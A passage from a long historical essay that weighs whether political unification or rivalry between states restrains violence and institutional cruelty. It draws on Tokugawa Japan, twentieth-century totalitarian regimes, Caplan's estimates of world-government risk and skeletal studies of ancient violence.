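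EBSCO's *Tenmei Famine* puts the national death toll at about 130,000 and criticises the shogunate for sending too little help. In a population of about 30 million, that is 43 deaths per 100,000 people a year over the decade, or 4 a year over the century. The true toll was probably higher, since the domain of Hirosaki alone would account for more than half of those deaths. The government's count of commoners fell by over 900,000 between 1780 and 1786, though some of those people were still alive and had only left the registers. Domains with food often forbade its export to hungry neighbours. A more unified government could have overruled them, but British officials in India had the power to control grain exports in 1876 and still let grain leave the country.

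### The persecution of Christians

Catholic missionaries arrived in 1549 and had about 300,000 Japanese followers by the early seventeenth century. Hideyoshi ordered the missionaries to leave in 1587 and crucified 26 Christians at Nagasaki in 1597. But he enforced the expulsion order half-heartedly because he wanted European trade, according to *The Beginning of Christian Suffering*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry. Ieyasu tolerated Christianity at first for the same reason. The shogunate banned Christianity in its own lands in 1612 and throughout Japan in 1614, partly because it feared that Spain would send soldiers after its missionaries.

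Enforcement initially depended on each lord. Nogueira Ramos (2021), in *Neither Apostates nor Martyrs*, describes how Matsukura Shigemasa, who became lord of Shimabara in 1616, left its Christians almost undisturbed for nine years. They paid their taxes, and he needed money to build a castle town. By late 1625, too many people knew that missionaries were hiding there for him to keep pretending he didn't, and the authorities arrested three Jesuits. He feared for his position, and about a hundred people died in the persecution there over the next eight years. Unlike the rival authorities over Jews in the Holy Roman Empire, Shigemasa had good reason to protect a minority, but a stronger ruler above him wanted the Christians gone.

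Officials preferred to make Christians renounce their faith rather than kill them, because crowds honoured the martyrs. They tortured Christians until they renounced, sometimes by hanging them upside down in a pit. Cristóvão Ferreira, a Portuguese Jesuit who had written long reports about the martyrs, renounced his faith in the pit in 1633 and later helped to interrogate other priests. According to MLIT's *The Expulsion of Christianity from Japan*, from 1629 officials also made suspects step on a Christian image. One inspector, quoted by Nogueira Ramos, noted that women doing this turned red, breathed heavily and sweated.

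The shogunate tightened its controls after the Shimabara rebellion. MLIT's *The Shimabara Rebellion and the Ban on Portuguese Ships* blames famine and the lords' harsh rule for the revolt, while Nogueira Ramos emphasises the guilt of Christians who had renounced their faith and feared for their souls. The shogunate sent about 120,000 troops, who killed nearly everyone in the rebels' castle. It then beheaded the lord whose misrule had helped provoke the revolt, and in 1639 it banned Portuguese ships.

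Households had to register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest certified that they were not Christians. The historian Ōhashi Yukihiro compared 44 territories and found that few inspected their people's religion in the 1620s and 1630s, but most did by the 1650s. Inspection became universal in the 1660s. In some places, villagers also had to form groups of five families that were responsible for each other. *Japan*, an article in the Christian magazine WORLD, reports that officials offered large rewards to informers. In 1657 the authorities rounded up 608 people in the domain of Ōmura and beheaded 411.

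New Advent, a Catholic encyclopedia, lists between 15 and 88 martyrs a year for the first seven years after the national ban, and 128 in 1622. Lists for the whole persecution contain roughly 2,000 to 4,000 names, excluding the Shimabara rebels. Even 4,000 would be little more than 1 percent of Japan's Christians, so the ban worked mainly by frightening the rest.

### How complete was the suppression?

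The last missionary died in 1644, and no church could operate openly for more than two hundred years. Yet in 1865, soon after French priests built a church for foreigners in Nagasaki, villagers from nearby Urakami came in and told a priest that they shared his faith. Tens of thousands of hidden Christians turned out to be living in the region.

They had survived partly because officials stopped looking closely. Nogueira Ramos describes a report on a 1660 inspection of 21 villages that gave more detail about harvests than about religion. Lords wanted steady taxes, and most temples needed their parishioners' money. Unlike the Spanish Inquisition, the authorities generally accepted outward obedience. They executed no one in the few eighteenth-century investigations. Hidden Christians also had a way to manage without priests. A Jesuit booklet of 1603 taught that God would forgive a sinner who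 was truly sorry and promised to confess later, and believers copied it by hand for 250 years.

The suppression nearly ended public Christian practice but was much less effective in private. Most families eventually lost the faith, and those who kept it had to deny it repeatedly in front of officials. After the Urakami villagers revealed that they were Christians, the government exiled about 3,400 of them to other parts of Japan, where more than 600 died. Western governments protested, and Japan stopped enforcing the ban in 1873.

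### The shogun who protected dogs

Tsunayoshi, the fifth Tokugawa shogun, who ruled from 1680 to 1709, used the same powers for a very different purpose, to protect animals and vulnerable people. From the 1680s he issued a series of laws on compassion for living things. *Shoguns and Animals* (Tsuruoka, 2016) lists rules that told people to feed stray dogs, report injured animals and limit the loads on working horses. Anyone who found an abandoned child had to care for it first instead of leaving it to the authorities. According to Bodart-Bailey's *The Dog Shogun*, Tsunayoshi also ordered the registration of pregnant women and young children to prevent infanticide, and made officials look after sick travellers.

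The penalties could be extreme. The government exiled one man for deserting a sick horse and an official for throwing a stone at a dove. It ordered ten men of samurai rank to kill themselves over a business that shot and sold birds, and sentenced another person to death. Informers could earn 30 gold coins for reporting someone who had killed a dog. Owners abandoned their dogs to avoid trouble, and the government evicted residents to build kennels for about 100,000 dogs. Townspeople had to pay part of the cost.

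Tsunayoshi's reputation as a mad tyrant should be treated with some caution, because samurai wrote most of the histories and his laws restrained samurai who kept large, dangerous dogs. Bodart-Bailey sees him as a ruler who rebelled against the values of his own class. But the executions under his law about mercy were cruel, and even a sympathetic account has to include them.

Tsunayoshi's nephew Ienobu succeeded him in 1709 and repealed the animal laws almost at once, although Tsunayoshi had asked for them to continue for a hundred years, according to Ienobu's adviser Arai Hakuseki. Some of Tsunayoshi's other measures seem to have lasted. According to Japan Up Magazine, people still observed the rule protecting abandoned children, and Sica writes in *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi* that a later shogun kept Tsunayoshi's system of rewards for people who cared devotedly for their parents.

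One ruler could therefore impose a moral reform that hardly anyone had asked for, and the next could cancel it within weeks. That check might disappear if AI let a ruler stay in power indefinitely. Tsunayoshi had no equivalent of the British Dissenters, whose votes kept the antislavery patrols at sea after individual ministers had left office. The ban on Christianity, however, outlasted thirteen changes of shogun. Each new shogun had reason to think the ban protected his family's power, whereas Tsunayoshi's kennels only cost him money.

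### How the order ended

In 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay near Edo, the shogun's capital (now Tokyo), and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate knew from Dutch reports that Britain had recently beaten China, and it gave in. Later treaties took away Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

A model by Koyama and colleagues helps explain why Japan was so poorly prepared. Suppose an attack does damage *D* at the coast and loses an amount *a* of its force with every mile inland, so that it reaches *D*/*a* miles. If a government can survive with a strip *s* miles wide undefended, it needs no defences until *D* is greater than *a* × *s*. For two centuries no foreign threat to Japan came near that level, but then Western fleets exceeded it. As in Ko and colleagues' model of China, strong threats from several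 sides can split a huge country, but a smaller country gains by pooling its resources under one government.

Satsuma and Chōshū, two large domains in the south-west, led this change rather than the shogunate. They had their own armies and treasuries, and both bought modern weapons after Western ships bombarded them in the 1860s. Together with two other domains, they overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and restored the emperor. The new government abolished the domains three years later. A singleton that really controlled its whole territory would have no foreign powers to expose its weakness, as they had exposed the shogunate's, and no domestic rivals with the means to replace it.

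Without Perry or someone like him, the shogunate might well have lasted several more generations. It had been short of money for decades and handled famine badly, and The Japan Times treats its collapse as proof that the old order was already rotting. But according to Moore, the peasants never tried to take over the state, and the political struggle of the 1860s was mainly about how to deal with foreigners. If the shogunate had survived, its cruelties might have too, since foreign pressure helped to end both the ban on Christianity and judicial torture. Japan abolished judicial torture in 1879, after its French legal adviser, Gustave Boissonade, heard a prisoner's cries and protested. The government was also trying to persuade Western countries to accept its courts at the time. In 1894 the newly unified state went to war with China.

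## Twentieth-century totalitarian states and their outside rivals

Foreign fleets exposed the weakness of the Tokugawa shogunate, and foreign rivals may also have limited how long the most murderous governments of the twentieth century could last. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks how likely a government like Stalin's or Hitler's is to take over the whole world and rule it for a thousand years. His answer depends mostly on how many independent countries survive.

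### Caplan's argument

An ordinary dictator mainly wants people to obey him, but totalitarian rulers also wanted to remake them. According to Caplan's *The totalitarian threat*, these rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. They used the rest to try to turn self-interested people into willing servants of the state. Few people want to change that much, so the rulers had to threaten terrible punishments and carry them out on a massive scale. Others, such as aristocrats, could not change the class they were born into, so regimes imprisoned or murdered them. Caplan's total of over 100 million civilian deaths must include the tens of millions who starved.

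The main regimes of this kind were short-lived, or at least their worst periods were. Summarizing his chapter on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If such regimes always fail quickly, the long-term danger is small, but if the dictators were merely unlucky, later ones could learn from their mistakes.

Caplan thinks the answer is succession. A founder who believes in his cause eventually dies, and his successors are less willing to kill for it. He could try to raise heirs who never doubt, but a regime that cuts its elite off from richer, freer countries will fall behind them in technology and weapons. If it lets its elite study and travel there, they will learn that people live better elsewhere. A world government would have no rivals, so its ruler could keep his heirs ignorant without becoming militarily vulnerable,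 and economic stagnation would hardly matter. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving abroad.

Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, he puts the chance at 3 percent if parents are free to use it as they like, but 10 percent if governments regulate it heavily, because a regime could use genetic tests to screen out people inclined to dissent.

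If the world could only keep as many countries as it has now or end up with one, Caplan's figures would imply about a 20 percent chance of unification, because 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0.1 is roughly 5. Yet he says in Utilitarian Podcast's *Podcast Bryan Caplan on open borders UBI totalitarianism AI* that uniting the world would probably take several world wars. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by a careers charity, gives a lower chance of lasting totalitarianism, below 1 percent. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, accepts Caplan's reasoning but guesses that even a world government would have a "far less than 50%" chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two. These are all guesses, since nobody has observed a world government. The historical cases can test only the reasoning behind Caplan's estimate that the risk is 250 times higher in a united world than in a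 divided one.

### Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge

Hitler was 56 when he killed himself in April 1945, with Soviet troops a few streets away. His regime had shown no sign of softening. Most of the roughly six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered died after mid-1941. German army officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 but failed.

Protest inside Germany won one partial concession. By August 1941, doctors had gassed about 70,000 disabled patients. The Catholic bishop of Münster condemned the murders in a sermon that month, and Hitler halted the gassings before the month ended. But hospital staff went on killing patients with drugs and hunger until the end of the war. Only foreign armies stopped the killing, so Nazi Germany is the strongest case for the value of outside rivals.

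The defeats of Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge are weaker evidence for the value of free rivals than for the value of rivals in general. The Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, and Stalin had helped Hitler divide Poland in 1939. In Cambodia, according to 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of the population in four years, or roughly 6,000 people per 100,000 a year. Communist Vietnam drove them from power in January 1979, largely because they had been raiding Vietnamese villages. The United States and China then supported the Khmer Rouge's claim to Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. The victims needed a neighbour with an army and its own reasons to invade, whether or not that neighbour was free.

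This kind of rescue also involves great loss of life. The Second World War killed something like 40 million people in Europe, including the victims of the Holocaust. Germany's enemies went to war because of its conquests, and they might well have left Hitler alone if he had murdered only people inside Germany's 1937 borders.

### The Soviet Union after Stalin

The Soviet secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, or roughly 200 per 100,000 people a year. In 1939 they recorded fewer than 3,000 in political cases, because Stalin had called off the terror. The largest fall in executions therefore came while he was alive, and he could have reversed it at any time.

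Stalin's death in March 1953 made the change last. The labour camps and colonies then held about 2.5 million prisoners, and another 2.75 million people lived in forced exile. Within three weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. By 1960 fewer than 600,000 prisoners remained. The government had also released nearly all the exiles but still barred many of them, including the ethnic Germans and Crimean Tatars, from returning to their home regions.

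Foreign rivals can't explain this timing. The United States was as hostile in the month after Stalin's death as in the month before, and the Korean War was still going on. The men around Stalin had a more immediate motive, since he had killed many of their predecessors and seemed to be preparing another purge. They had the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, shot in December 1953. After that, Soviet politicians who lost a power struggle usually retired on a pension.

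In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan offers a more general explanation. Revolutions reward fanatics who take risks and don't mind bloodshed, while an established regime attracts cautious careerists. A reader he quotes adds that the first dictator gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so his successor is likely to be milder. Neither mechanism depends on a foreign rival, and both could work under a world government.

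The outside world did more to bring about the end of communist rule in 1991. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had toured Italy, France and Canada as a party official and seen how far behind his country was. He is a good example of the heir in Caplan's dilemma, who learns too much abroad. The cost of matching American weapons also gave him a reason to reform the economy.

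But the decision not to shoot was still Gorbachev's. In Caplan's view, given on Econlib, Gorbachev didn't see the danger until only mass murder could have saved his power, and he was too squeamish for it. Baltic partisans fought the Soviets into the early 1950s and mass independence movements formed in 1988, so another Econlib post goes too far in saying there was little resistance in the Baltic republics until Gorbachev let the Eastern European satellites go. But the post is right that open opposition grew once people stopped expecting the government to kill them.

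Mass killing in the Soviet Union ended with Stalin's death in 1953, 38 years before the regime itself ended, and for different reasons. A Soviet-style world government would probably also have stopped killing on that scale after its dictator died, but it is much less clear that the government itself would have ended.

### The Great Leap famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. In a population of about 650 million, that is 850 to 2,300 deaths per 100,000 people a year over the three years, or 250 to 690 a year averaged over the decade. The range is wide partly because many deaths went unrecorded and demographers have to guess how many people would have died without the famine.

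In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The state moved farm workers into industry and took control of all food. Peasants had to eat in communal kitchens and could not keep their own grain or leave to look for food elsewhere. Each autumn officials collected grain to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and fill reserves. Local leaders who wanted promotion greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, which it later cut to 200 million. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a hunt for other critics, which made it dangerous to report a shortage.

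Grain output per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959. Meng and colleagues show that this fall and the large amounts the state took can't together explain the famine, though many historians blame them. After the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. They calculate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,870 for heavy work and healthy children. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Only in the famine years did more people die in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

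They attribute this to regional quotas that the government set in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily change. The government also took a larger share from productive regions, since it aimed to leave peasants everywhere with just enough to work. An invented example shows the danger. Suppose a rich province expects 400 kilograms of grain per person and a poor one expects 240. The state plans to leave 200 in each, so it sets quotas of 200 and 40. Then both harvests fall by 15 percent, to 340 and 204, but the quotas stay the same. The rich province keeps 140 kilograms per person and the poor one keeps 164. If people need 150 to survive, those in the rich province starve, even though moving 12 kilograms per person from the poor province to the rich one would give both 152.

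Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigidity accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Since official harvest figures from those years are suspect, they estimated harvests from weather and soil. They also used the 1990 census to find counties where unusually few people born around the famine were still alive. Both checks showed the same pattern. They cite a study by James Kung and Shuo Chen that attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. False reports probably made rigid quotas deadlier, because an inflated harvest figure one year could raise the target for the next.

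The famine was brutal, even though it was an error. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that officials and militia beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death, many of them for hiding food or failing to work. But nobody at the top seems to have wanted tens of millions of peasants to starve. The government had no quick way of learning what was happening in the villages, and it punished people who might have told it.

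The Chinese government did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent grain back to the villages, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. No rival forced this change, and Mao was still in power. Foreign countries sold China the imported grain, but few outsiders knew how severe the famine was. François Mitterrand, later president of France, visited in 1961 and denied that there was a famine.

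The Great Leap's rules covered nearly all of China, so the same mistake starved people in many provinces. In Japan, a bad quota in one domain did not apply to the other 260. But dividing China into small states would not have guaranteed better relief, since Japanese domains with food refused to sell it to hungry neighbours in the 1780s.

### China after Mao

Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his successor had arrested the most radical leaders, including Mao's widow, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was in charge. As in Moscow, many of the survivors had personal reasons to change course. Mao had twice removed Deng from office, and Red Guards, the young militants of Mao's Cultural Revolution, had crippled Deng's son. On Econlib, Caplan calls China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng rather than another Maoist fanatic. Luck played a part, but a party full of people whom Mao had persecuted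 was likely to produce a leader similar to Deng.

The outside world had more influence on what the reformers did. In 1978 the vice-premier Gu Mu led a delegation around Western Europe, and Deng visited car and electronics factories in Japan and then went to Singapore. Many people were also fleeing to Hong Kong, where wages were far higher. In 1980 the government opened a special zone for foreign investment at Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. Some reforms began within China. Villagers in Anhui, one of the provinces worst hit by the famine, secretly divided their collective fields among families.

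Japan and Hong Kong had been richer than China for years, but Mao ignored them. Their example began to matter after he died, when his successors were looking for something to copy. Without foreign examples, Deng might still have stopped the persecutions, but he would have known less about how to run a market economy and had less reason to hurry.

The Communist Party also stayed in power. Its troops killed at least several hundred people when they crushed the protests in June 1989, and since 2017 the authorities have detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in the western region of Xinjiang. Nothing since 1976 has come near the death toll of the Great Leap, but foreign trade and criticism have not ended repression.

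### How war and rivalry helped to create these regimes

Caplan's comparison of a divided world with a united one leaves out part of the benefit of unity, because wars between states helped bring these governments to power. The Bolsheviks took over Russia in 1917 during a war that had ruined the army and emptied the shops. Hitler built his political career on Germany's defeat in that war. Japan's invasion of China in 1937 weakened the Nationalist government, which had nearly destroyed Mao's forces. The war in Vietnam spread into Cambodia before the Khmer Rouge won there.

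Fear of foreign rivals also made some policies harsher. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. The state took grain from the peasants to pay for industrialization, and up to 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1932 to 1933. Mao promised to overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years. Competition between states, which Scheidel credits with making Europe rich, could therefore also push a state that had fallen behind to starve its own farmers.

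A world government would have no foreign war to justify its cruelty, though its rulers could still invent traitors at home. Stalin used both excuses, accusing many of his victims of spying for Germany, Poland or Japan. Rivals made totalitarian rule more likely both to begin and to end. If Caplan's 250-fold gap reflects only their role in ending it, the gap is probably too large.

### Snyder on destroyed states

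In *Black Earth* (2015), the historian Timothy Snyder argues that Jews were in the greatest danger where Germany or the Soviet Union had destroyed the state they lived in. A state gave its citizens passports, courts and officials who might delay an order. These protections disappeared with the state, and the Germans could recruit local people who wanted the victims' property or needed to hide their own past collaboration with the Soviets. In Estonia, which the Soviets and then the Germans occupied, about 99 percent of the Jews still there when the Germans arrived were murdered. In Denmark, where the government stayed in place under occupation, about 99 percent of Jewish citizens survived. Their survival also depended on a foreign refuge, since most of them crossed to neutral Sweden in fishing boats in October 1943.

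Bulgaria also fits the argument. Its government refused to hand over about 48,000 Jews who were Bulgarian citizens, but it had denied citizenship to Jews in the lands it took from Greece and Yugoslavia, and it deported more than 11,000 of them.

Hungary is harder to explain this way. After German troops entered the country in March 1944, Hungarian officials and police helped to deport about 430,000 Jews in eight weeks, with Hungary's head of state still in office. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews also died, although Dutch civil servants had stayed in their posts and kept excellent records. Germany itself had an intact state. Such a state could slow the murder or carry out much of it, depending on who controlled it, much as a secure ruler in the Holy Roman Empire could protect Jews or expel them.

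Even with these exceptions, Snyder's argument changes the comparison between unity and division, because the Nazis did most of their killing in countries they were trying to absorb into an empire, where they had removed the old government and not yet built a settled one. For minorities there, conquest was more dangerous than independence and, as far as anyone can tell, more dangerous than life under a long-established empire.

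### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan's account of how rivals limit tyranny. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the communists ruled Russia, and has handed power from father to son twice. All that time, North Korea has bordered a rival that speaks the same language, South Korea. South Korea is a democracy with more than twenty times the North's income per person, and its capital is about 50 kilometres from the border.

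The Kims avoided the choice between ignorance and weakness by accepting a very poor country and spending heavily on weapons. A regime that can destroy Seoul and has been able to test nuclear bombs since 2006 doesn't need to match South Korea's industry. Caplan accepts much of this. On Utilitarian Podcast he says that the nuclear arsenal might give the regime "near immortality", and he gives Kim Jong Un an 80 percent chance of ruling until he dies.

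The regime executes people for distributing South Korean films, so it clearly fears comparison. But it has kept most people from acting on what they know. Only about 34,000 North Koreans have ever reached the South, and fewer than 70 a year arrived in 2021 and 2022, after the government sealed the border during the pandemic. Guards may shoot people who try to cross, and relatives who stay behind may go to prison. China sends back many of those who get through.

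Other countries have also kept the North Korean regime alive. Chinese troops saved it in 1950, and Chinese trade has supported it since. The famine of the 1990s is commonly thought to have killed two to three million people, according to Meng and colleagues, though some later studies put the toll below 500,000. Even South Korea and the United States sent food during the famine, which saved lives and probably also helped the Kims stay in power.

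Family rule is another problem for the theory. According to Econlib, Caplan expects hereditary dictators to be less bloodthirsty than others and more willing to give up power, because they don't have to compete for it. Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013, and his half-brother died in a 2017 nerve-agent attack that South Korea and the United States blame on him. Whatever his temperament, an heir has good reason to be ruthless if he grows up knowing that reform could put him in prison.

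### How long extreme cruelty lasted

| Regime | In power | Deadliest period | What ended that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 1941–1945 | Foreign armies |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 1932–1933 and 1937–1938 | Stalin's own changes of policy |
| Communist China | 1949 to now | 1959–1961 | A change of policy under Mao |
| Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979 | 1975–1979 | Vietnam's invasion |
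| North Korea | 1948 to now | Korean War, then the 1990s famine | An armistice; food aid and illegal markets |

In all five countries, killing at the highest rates lasted only a few years at a time. A state that kills or starves several percent of its people a year soon runs short of workers and soldiers, which gives even a brutal ruler a reason to stop. Stalin and Mao both stopped, but each could have started again. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 killed perhaps another one to two million people. Only the deaths of Stalin and Mao made a return to mass killing unlikely in Russia and China. Hitler and the Khmer Rouge were still killing when foreign soldiers arrived.

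Cruelty to a smaller share of the population has no such limit. In 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that North Korea held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps, some of them for a relative's supposed crime. That is about 400 of every 100,000 North Koreans, too few to damage the economy or the army. The camps have existed since about the 1950s.

A totalitarian state can last much longer than the Nazis' twelve years. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, a statistical study of governments from 1800 to 2018, gives autocracies of all kinds a typical lifetime of 69 years. North Korea has already lasted longer than that, with rivals on its border the whole time. A world government would face no rivals like those that stopped Hitler, but rivals may also leave a stable, well-armed tyranny alone for generations, as they have with North Korea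 and its camps.

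## What the cases share and what larger samples show

Two facts don't fit a simple rule that rivals restrain cruelty. Roman emperors ended crucifixion without pressure from a rival, and North Korea has kept its camps through decades of rivalry. Here are the answers to the four questions for all seven cases.

| Case | Wars between states | Violence within states | Institutional cruelties | How long they lasted |
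|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Centuries of conquest, then rare in the interior | Probably fell in some provinces; revolts and civil wars | Slavery, torture, crucifixion, the arena | Emperors ended crucifixion after at least 500 years; slavery outlasted the western empire |
| Europe after Rome | Frequent | Murder fell steeply, at least in the west | Judicial torture, religious persecution | Torture lasted about 500 years and ended state by state |
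| Unified China | Rarer than in Europe | Low in settled times, enormous in collapses | Footbinding, slicing, literary inquisitions | Footbinding and slicing lasted over 900 years |
| Holy Roman Empire | Included the Thirty Years' War | Mob attacks and village witch hunts | Pogroms, expulsions, witch trials | The worst witch trials lasted about a century |
| Atlantic slave trade | Frequent among the slave-trading empires | Slave raids and revolts; no overall rate | The slave trade and plantation slavery | The trade lasted over 350 years |
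| Tokugawa Japan | Almost none for two centuries | Few large revolts after 1638; murder rate unknown | Persecution of Christians, torture, outcaste status | The ban on Christianity lasted about 260 years |
| Totalitarian states | World wars helped create some and destroy others | Mass killing by the state | Terror, prison camps, man-made famine | The worst killing lasted a few years; North Korea's camps, about seventy so far |

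In Rome, China and Japan, unification made wars between states rarer, but only after conquests that killed very large numbers of people. People also became safer without complete unification. Murder fell in England without a European empire, and Japan's lords kept their own armies through the long peace. Slavery, torture and persecution, by contrast, existed under one ruler and under many, and they usually ended when people with power, at home or abroad, turned against them. A central government could end or spread such practices quickly over a large area.

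Seven famous cases can't show how typical these patterns are. Archaeologists have examined thousands of ordinary people's skeletons, which allow a broader test of the claim about violence, but not of the claim about cruelty.

### Skeletons from the ancient Middle East

Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, assembled records of 3,539 skeletons from Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They looked for weapon wounds and head injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit. Falls tend to injure the eyes, nose and brow, while attackers aim for the top of the head, according to Scientific American's *Ancient Skulls Reveal Shifts in Human Violence across Millennia*. The team found weapon wounds or head injuries above the brim line in 323 people, or 9.1 percent.

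They then compared other periods with the Chalcolithic, or Copper Age, when the first cities grew. They adjusted for region, for whether a site was in a town or the countryside, and for battle sites and royal tombs, where mourners sometimes killed servants to accompany a dead ruler. The percentages below are rough conversions from the study's logarithms.

| Period (BCE) | Skeletons | Politics | Trauma compared with the Chalcolithic |
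|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic and earlier, before 4500 | 1,186 | Scattered villages | About 74% lower |
| Chalcolithic, 4500–3300 | 581 | First cities and weak early states | – |
| Early Bronze Age, 3300–2000 | 1,175 | City-states, then the first empires | About 55% lower |
| Middle Bronze Age, 2000–1550 | 199 | Competing states with courts and law codes | About 84% lower |
| Late Bronze Age, 1550–1200 | 65 | Large kingdoms | No clear difference |
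| Iron Age, 1200–400 | 333 | Collapse, then empires such as Assyria | About 67% lower |

Baten and colleagues think crowding and inequality made the first cities dangerous because their rulers could not yet settle disputes. Violence declined as states acquired officials, written laws and courts, even though the climate was getting drier. Accounting for droughts, iron weapons, horses and population hardly changed the estimates for the Bronze Age.

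This is good evidence that capable government makes people safer, but poor evidence that unification does. The safest period came after the empires of Akkad and Ur had fallen, when many rival states were fighting for supremacy. Trauma was higher later, when Assyria ruled a much larger area.

The evidence is also weaker than the total number of skeletons suggests. Two-thirds of them came from Turkey, and in a simple comparison the fall there after the Chalcolithic could easily have been chance. Only twelve Chalcolithic skeletons came from Mesopotamia, which had the most developed early states. The sample includes so few people from the Middle Bronze Age that the true fall could be anywhere from 34 to 96 percent.

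The later rise is less certain than the early peak. More than 60 percent of the Iron Age skeletons came from Iran, and across the whole sample 18.6 percent of people from Iran had injuries, against 6.3 percent from Mesopotamia. Once the analysis accounted for region and type of burial, Iron Age trauma was no higher than in the Early Bronze Age, though still higher than in the Middle Bronze Age. Kemp cites the later rise as evidence that the violence attributed to collapse comes from building new empires. But the Iron Age sample covers 800 years that included both collapse and empire-building, so it can't separate their effects.

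Studies from other regions are similarly mixed. *Broken Skulls and the State!* reports that over 30 percent of skeletons from 1000 to 1450 CE in some Andean highlands have injuries, and that violence seems to have declined under Inca rule. But UC Davis' *Being Part of a 'Civilization' Only Reduces Violence If You're a Woman* describes an Andean study in which living in a state made only women safer. Manuel Eisner, who compiled the English murder rates, and a colleague named Peng reviewed the worldwide skeletal evidence in 2026. As quoted in *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, they found some of the highest rates of trauma in periods of "civil war, imperial collapse, or contested sovereignty". In a few regions, the lowest rates were in settled communities without a state.

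### Two thousand years of European skeletons

Baten and Steckel (2019), in *The History of Violence in Europe*, used a similar measure for about 4,700 adults from more than 70 sites and found head injuries or weapon wounds in 5.5 percent. The rate did not fall much between Roman times and the end of the Middle Ages. It peaked in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when more than a tenth of men had injuries, and then fell continuously. Women's rate was a quarter to a third of men's but rose and fell at the same times.

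Baten and Steckel list political fragmentation among the causes of the late medieval peak, because strong empires in central Europe and Italy had weakened and small towns could start their own wars. They also list population growth, a colder climate, plague and religious intolerance. Their sample can't be used to test the political explanation where it matters most, because it has no late medieval skeletons from central or south-eastern Europe. The long decline that followed, like the fall in English murder rates, happened while Europe was still divided. Baten and Steckel attribute the decline to stronger states and more education.

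The lowest rates came from what is now the Netherlands. Baten and Steckel credit the Frisians, early medieval merchants who kept order because robbery and feuding were bad for trade. The Frisians had a commercial network, not an empire like Rome's.

Only 8 percent of the sample, fewer than 400 people, is older than the Middle Ages, and most of those people lived in the late Roman period. So the series can't show whether the Roman peace reduced violence or whether the empire's fall increased it. The late medieval rise in the series also doesn't appear in court records or in the killings of kings, though the share of noblemen who died in battle did go up in the fourteenth century.

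### Morris: conquest made people safer

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that large states save lives. He says that war, over thousands of years, created bigger societies whose governments then suppressed violence among their own people. According to Stanford Classics, he thinks a Stone Age person had a 10 or even 20 percent chance of dying violently, compared with 1 or 2 percent in the twentieth century, including both world wars.

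An earlier paper, *The Evolution of War* (Morris 2012), explains the mechanism. Hunter-gatherers who lost a fight could move away, but defeated farmers could not, because other farmers already held the surrounding land. The winners absorbed them into a larger society. *War, What Is It Good For?* (2014), an extract published in Defense One, explains that the rulers of this society kept order because peaceful subjects were easier to tax. Slides from a 2016 LSE lecture call war "the worst way" to create safer societies, but almost the only way people have found.

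Morris doesn't claim that every war helped. Turchin quotes him as saying that the wars that built large societies were often crueller and deadlier than prehistoric ones. Morris also thinks that between about 200 and 1400 CE, wars in much of Eurasia kept breaking up large states as well as creating them.

The weakest part of Morris's case is his starting estimate that one in ten to one in five people died violently before there were states. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* gives figures for 2,363 people who lived in Europe before it had states. On average across six regions, about 11 percent had head injuries and about 3 percent had fatal ones. Eisner and Peng's worldwide range for injuries around the time of death is similar, at 1 to 3 percent. Many fatal wounds miss the skull, so the true death rate must have been higher. But for Morris's estimate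 to be right, the European figures would have to miss roughly 70 to 85 percent of violent deaths.

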